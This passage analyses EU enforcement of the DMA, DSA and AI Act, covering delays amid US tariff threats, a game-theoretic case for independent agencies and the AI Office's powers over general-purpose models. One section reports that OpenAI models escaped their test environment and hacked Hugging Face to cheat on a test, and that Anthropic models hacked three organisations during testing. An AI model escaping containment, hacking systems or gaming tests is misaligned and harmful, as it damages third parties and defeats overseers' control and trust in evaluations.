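Zenner and Koomen say that the Commission put off its decisions on Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats. They also say that in early 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally ordered the delay of a Google Search fine that the competition department had already prepared.

The evidence cited for the 2025 claim is Politico reports from March and April of that year. The Commission missed its 12-month target in both cases, but only by 29 days. Politics may explain the delay, although a delay that short would be unremarkable in any first case under a new law.

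The Google claim is more serious and has weaker support. Zenner and Koomen state it as fact, but they cite a press release from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, about a protest by more than 30 civil society organisations. The press release's title calls the backdown "reported". The Commission's announcement of the fines does not mention a postponement and describes a thorough investigation and extensive dialogue with Google. The Commission's senior technology officials said in March 2025 that they did not target American companies.

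The two steering cases allow a rough test of political delay, since the Commission opened them on the same day under the same rule. It decided Google's case 15 months after Apple's. It had issued Google's preliminary findings almost nine months after Apple's, and most of those nine months passed before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The other six months of delay came between the findings and the decision, when American pressure was strong. Political delay could explain those six months, but so could the time the Commission spent examining Google's proposed changes.

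Bruegel notes that Washington demanded concessions on digital rules in November 2025 in return for lower steel tariffs. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, accused Washington of blackmail, while French President Emmanuel Macron said Brussels was afraid to tackle American technology firms. In December, the Trump administration threatened European companies including Spotify, SAP and Siemens. The Commission fined Google anyway, which risked escalating tensions with Washington, according to Digital Journal's *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026).

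Staff shortages may also have slowed the cases. Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission "faces a 76% staffing shortfall" in DMA supervision. Their source is an MLex report from April 2025, in which Olivier Guersent, then head of the competition department, described its enforcers as "grossly understaffed". They do not say how many posts the percentage refers to, so it is unclear whether the Commission fell short of the 80 staff it had planned for the DMA or whether Guersent thought it needed far more. The figure was 17 months old when they used it in the present tense, and Guersent had an obvious interest in a larger budget.

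### The threat as a game

In the Bruegel brief, the economist Mario Mariniello uses game theory to argue that an independent enforcer would resist such threats better. In his model, the EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against American firms, and the United States chooses whether to impose a tariff. He assumes that enforcement benefits the EU more than it hurts the United States, that a trade war hurts both, and that the EU loses more from a trade war than it gains from enforcement.

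Suppose the EU gains 3 from enforcement and the United States loses 1, while in a trade war the EU loses 5 and the United States loses 4.

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −5 | EU 3, US −1 |
| EU refrains | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without a binding threat, the EU does better by enforcing, whether or not Washington imposes a tariff, and Washington does better without a tariff, whatever the EU does. So the EU enforces and Washington imposes no tariff. But if Washington credibly commits to answering every enforcement decision with a tariff, the EU gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it refrains. It therefore refrains, and Washington gets what it wants without imposing a tariff.

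If an agency cannot drop a case for political reasons, the bottom row of the table no longer applies. The US government then gets −5 if it imposes a tariff and −1 if it does not, so a rational government gives up the threat.

The argument assumes that Washington is willing to harm itself to carry out its threats against the Commission, but would stop doing so once it faced an agency. Mariniello answers that retaliation would become untenable over time, but he also cites the 2025 American car tariffs on Canada and Mexico as a self-defeating policy that the administration adopted anyway. Each round of retaliation would leave the EU with a payoff of −2, when a Commission free to yield could have had 0. After three such rounds, the EU would need two rounds of undisturbed enforcement to recover its losses. An agency is therefore worth the risk only if Washington gives up fairly soon.

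In January 2026 the US State Department threatened retaliation after Ofcom, the UK's independent communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. Mariniello considers the threat empty because ministers do not control Ofcom's investigations or fines. But Ofcom's independence did not prevent the threat, and ministers can still ask Parliament to change the law that Ofcom enforces.

The same weakness would exist in the EU. As examples of the Commission yielding to American pressure, Mariniello cites a digital levy it shelved in 2021 and sovereignty requirements it dropped from a planned cloud certification scheme in 2024. Both were proposed rules, so an independent enforcement agency would have made no difference to either.

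The Google fines are also hard to reconcile with the model, which predicts that the Commission refrains when it faces a committed threat. The threat may have become less credible after the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the president needed Congress's approval for the kind of tariffs he had been using. Another trade law still lets him retaliate against discriminatory foreign measures, however. Or the Commission may value enforcing its rules more than the model assumes.

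### One agency for the DSA, or one for all three laws

The game alone would justify moving enforcement of the DMA to an agency as much as enforcement of the DSA. But Mariniello recommends an agency only for the DSA, where he thinks political pressure is greatest because of the dispute over free speech. He concedes that there was no evidence by March 2026 that the Commission had enforced any of the three laws wrongly, but notes that cases it failed to open would be hard to detect. His case rests on the risk that the Commission will distort enforcement, either by yielding to political pressure or by using its powers to protect European firms from foreign competitors.

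Bruegel supports this concern with research on other regulators. One study found that American bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Another, covering competition authorities in 30 countries, found that formally independent authorities had better reputations for quality. Further work found that this benefit disappears when governments keep informal control. None of this research examined a regulator facing tariff threats from a foreign government, so it supports independence in general more than it supports the game-theoretic model.

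Mariniello objects to a DMA agency mainly because enforcement would lose its links with competition policy. For example, gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions, and its merger officials can use that information. An agency and the Commission might also pursue the same firm twice for the same conduct, which EU law forbids. The legal risk under the *Meroni* doctrine would also be highest for a DMA agency, because the DMA powers resemble the competition powers that the treaty gives to the Commission. Even for the DSA, where these problems are smaller, he expects that moving enforcement to an agency would take three to four years and that the agency would need 200 to 250 staff.

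Zenner and Koomen want a single Digital Enforcement Agency for the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. They would create it during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period by converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages spending programmes. The Commission would still designate gatekeepers and very large platforms, and the agency would investigate and fine them. It would have 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission's enforcement teams.

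The proposal presents converting an existing body as faster and cheaper than creating a new one, and its summary promises "no standalone legislative proposal". Yet the detailed plan requires a founding act as well as amendments to each of the laws concerned, because the existing body has no power to enforce rules against private firms. That body would contribute offices and administrative staff, which are probably the easiest parts of a regulator to build. The plan also assigns 70 people to gatekeepers, fewer than the 80 the Commission had planned, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal's complaint about understaffing.

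They reply to Mariniello that the DMA will be more settled by 2028. That addresses timing, but he objected to moving the DMA mostly because of its ties to competition law, which will not weaken with time. Their long-term answer is to take competition decisions away from the Commission as well, which would require a treaty change approved by all 27 member states.

Governments have become more open to the idea of a single digital regulator since the DSA negotiations. Ministers from 13 countries had it on their agenda when they met in October 2025, according to Bruegel. In January 2026, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include several of the firms concerned, proposed a European Digital Agency.

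For the DMA, the most useful part of Zenner and Koomen's plan may be its binding deadlines for each stage of a case, with missed deadlines referred to an appeal board. This part doesn't require an agency. Under the DMA, the Commission must only "endeavour" to close non-compliance cases within 12 months, and it overshot that target by 16 months with Google. Specification decisions have a mandatory six-month limit. The Commission met that limit twice in 2026, both times in decisions against Google, during the same months when von der Leyen was reportedly holding back the search fine.

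## The AI Act: the same choice for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act divides enforcement much as the DSA does. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also checks product safety, supervise most AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 88 gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusive powers over the providers of general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained program that produces text, images or code, and a system is a product built on it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models, which are general-purpose models.

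The AI Office has no legal identity of its own. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so the commissioners remain responsible for what it decides. The Act requires national AI authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" but contains no such rule for the Office, a gap that critics also found in the DSA.

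All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give technical information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

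These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have a transition period until August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

### How the AI Omnibus widened the Office's reach

Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, before much of it applied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, mainly delays and simplifies the rules for high-risk systems, but it also gives the AI Office more systems to supervise. Under the original Act, the Office could supervise a system if its provider had also developed the model behind it. The Omnibus makes this power exclusive and extends it to cases where the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also has the Office supervise any AI system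 that forms part or all of a very large platform or search engine. The chatbot Grok qualifies on both grounds, because X and the developer of Grok's model belong to the same group and X is a very large platform.

If a French start-up builds a product on OpenAI's model, the national authority normally remains responsible for supervising that product. National authorities also supervise some sensitive uses, including medical devices, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, even when the same group provides both the model and the system built on it.

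The Office can enter and seal business premises, impose daily penalties and reclaim the cost of a case from a company that broke the rules when it enforces the Act on the AI systems in its charge. It has none of these powers over models, because the Omnibus left the enforcement articles for models unchanged. The Commission could therefore inspect OpenAI's premises in the EU to check whether ChatGPT complies, but not to check whether the model inside it does. The gap may be smaller in practice, since the Omnibus lets the Office use evidence from a case about a system for any purpose under the AI Act.

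For now, the Office can use its new powers over AI systems mainly to enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules, because the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The powers over models

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the provider must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the other powers depend on this one, because the AI Office cannot judge a provider without reliable information about how it trained a model and what the model can do.

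Article 92 allows the Office to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office may do this when a provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider must give access through a programming interface or other technical means, and the Commission can ask for source code. Detailed rules on access and the choice of experts entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

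Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, as it can under the DSA.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties, withholding information, refusing access or ignoring a corrective measure. The limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to three-quarters of its annual turnover.

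The text of the Act only weakly supports press reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, such as Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Article 92 does not mention release, but Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models and excludes research, testing and development before that point. A company that has never released a model could probably refuse access.

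The position of an established provider is less clear. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. The Commission could argue that it needs to examine such a model early to investigate systemic risk. Even if a court agreed, the Act would not require the Commission's approval before a model is released.

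### Compared with the DSA and DMA

| | DSA | DMA | AI Act: models | AI Act: systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services with more than 45 million monthly EU users | Designated gatekeepers | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Systems from the same group as their model, and AI in very large platforms or search engines |
| National role | Enforce general duties alongside the Commission | Help with investigations | Advise through the European AI Board | Request action and assist the Office |
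| On-site inspections | Yes | Yes | No, but the Office can test the model | Yes |
| Interim measures | Yes, if users risk serious damage | Yes, if users risk serious and irreparable damage | No separate power | Provisional restrictions if a company does not correct a risky system |
| Fine cap (share of worldwide turnover) | 6% | 10%, or 20% for repeat breaches | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually 7% or €35 million for banned practices and 3% or €15 million for other breaches |
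| Fee funding | Annual fee of up to 0.05% of net income | None | None | No annual fee, but the Office can reclaim costs after a breach |

The Commission has less leverage over model providers than over platforms or gatekeepers. Alphabet's maximum fine under the AI Act would be about €10.7 billion, less than a third of the DMA maximum. The lack of daily penalties may matter more, because a provider could ignore a request to withdraw a model without owing a further penalty for each day of delay.

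The power to seek withdrawal is nevertheless stronger than anything in the DSA. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider directly to withdraw a model. To suspend a platform under the DSA, it has to ask the coordinator in the platform's home country to seek a temporary court order, and it can do so only after other measures have failed.

Testing advanced models is expensive, and because model providers pay no fees, the AI Office depends on the EU budget for this work. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

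### From voluntary access to formal requests

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI offered it access to a new model while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, which had raised cybersecurity concerns. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and that 40 AI Office staff work on AI safety. Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the new powers began.

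Two incidents that month showed why access mattered. During an OpenAI test, two of the company's models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Anthropic then disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported.

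Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. But a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Even if that is correct, the Commission could not yet compel either company to fill gaps in its account.

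On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some.

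Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which could lead recipients to think that they did not have to answer. For AI systems, the Omnibus distinguishes a simple request from a formal decision. A company need not answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a false or misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction, and a provider can be fined for not responding. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Those duties concern models, so Article 91 is the likely legal basis and the recipients probably had to answer.

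Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the Office was very cooperative before August and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to be ready. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. Whistleblowers could be particularly useful because the AI Act gives independent auditors and outside researchers no role comparable to the one they have in examining very large platforms under the DSA.

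In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests concerned the summer's incidents, and the Office sent them after judging the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. If the answers are also insufficient, Article 92 would allow the Office to evaluate the models itself.

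The companies may object that the Act does not cover what happened. Lawyers disagree about whether it applies to models that escape a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The exclusion for testing before release could help OpenAI with one of its two models, which was unreleased, but would help less with the other, its flagship. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. The Commission would then be least able to demand information about a company's newest models, which may be the most dangerous.

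*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, on its enforcement work. By early December, the Commission had not announced any fine or corrective measure against a model provider.

### ChatGPT under two Commission teams

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA in August 2026, so the stricter platform duties apply to OpenAI from December. The DSA team supervises ChatGPT as an online service, while the AI Office supervises both ChatGPT as an AI system and the model behind it.

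Suppose ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous advice about dieting. The DSA team could ask whether OpenAI had assessed and reduced the risks to minors on its service, while the AI Office could ask whether the company had adequately tested the model for harmful manipulation. Both teams might need many of the same internal documents and test results.

The Omnibus is meant to coordinate the DSA team and the AI Office. Any examination of an AI system in a very large platform starts with the risk assessment, countermeasures and audit under the DSA. The DSA team may ask for the AI Office's opinion, and the Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards. Both must take account of fines already imposed for the same conduct, so that OpenAI does not pay twice for it.

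However, according to the Omnibus preamble, the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This weakens one of the original arguments for choosing the Commission, that it could combine what it learned under several laws. If OpenAI refused, each team would have to request the same documents separately. Zenner and Koomen say that the AI Office and the platform teams have already struggled to coordinate on deepfakes, though they give no details.

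### Can the Commission keep up with new models?

A case as slow as the one against X would be a greater problem for AI models than for social networks. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly a hundredfold during a 24-month case, for example from two hours when the Commission opened the case to 200 hours by the decision.

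This is only an illustration, because METR measures mainly software tasks, the trend may slow, and a model that can work for longer is not necessarily proportionally more dangerous. But the model at issue could well be obsolete by the time the Commission decides. The Commission could still fine a provider for poor testing, as it fined Temu over an old risk assessment, and the fine might make the provider more careful with later models. It would do little about a risk in those models that the Commission had not yet examined.

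The AI Act does allow quicker action, because the Commission can request corrective measures under Article 93 without first fining the provider. The procedural rules do not require long delays either. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that a draft of the implementing regulation gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. But the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a model case, whereas the DMA sets one for specification decisions.

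If the Commission starts with the breaches that are easiest to prove, as it did under the DSA, its first cases against model providers will probably concern missing documentation, an incomplete training-data summary or a false answer to an information request. Judging whether a provider did enough to prevent loss of control is much harder, because there is no settled test for it.

Pressure from Washington could slow these cases too, since several of the leading model providers are American.

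### Should an agency take over?

In the Bruegel brief, Mariniello recommends leaving AI enforcement with the Commission for now. He argues that the rules are too unstable to hand enforcement to an agency, and that while they are changing, the people who enforce them should remain close to those who draft them. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no provisions on general-purpose models; lawmakers added them after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In November 2025, before the Act had fully taken effect, the Commission proposed amendments.

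He sees less legal risk in an AI agency than in one for the DMA, because the AI Act resembles product safety law and leaves the enforcer little discretion under the *Meroni* doctrine. That seems too optimistic for models with systemic risk, since he acknowledges elsewhere in his brief that judging whether a company has done enough about large-scale risks may be somewhat subjective.

Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant rules will have been in force for two years by 2028, when the next EU budget period begins. The Omnibus hardly changed the rules for models, which partly supports their argument. But changes in the technology also make the rules unstable, and two years of enforcement would not prevent that. If models keep improving at anything like the rate METR measured, lawmakers may need to revise the rules repeatedly, and an agency that had to wait for stable rules might never take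 over.

Mariniello's concern about expertise is therefore more persuasive than his concern about timing. The evaluation unit has only 36 people, so even a few departures during a move to an agency could interrupt its work. Zenner and Koomen would eventually assign 140 people to general-purpose models and data processing, based on ten for each of up to 14 companies. The Commission sent its August requests to more than twice that many companies, although some may need much less supervision than others.

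Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must review the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028. It then has until August 2029 to consider if a separate EU agency should enforce the Act. In the second review, the Commission would be judging whether to give up its own powers. Both reviews fall after the start of the next budget period, so Zenner and Koomen want a proposal ready sooner. If lawmakers waited for the second review and then built an agency at AMLA's pace, it would not be fully operational before 2033.

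The 2028 review could lead to a more limited change much sooner. Lawmakers have already given the AI Office the power to carry out inspections and impose daily penalties for AI systems, and they could extend both powers to models. They could also introduce an annual fee, like the one very large platforms pay, to help fund the evaluation unit whether it stays in the Commission or moves to an agency.
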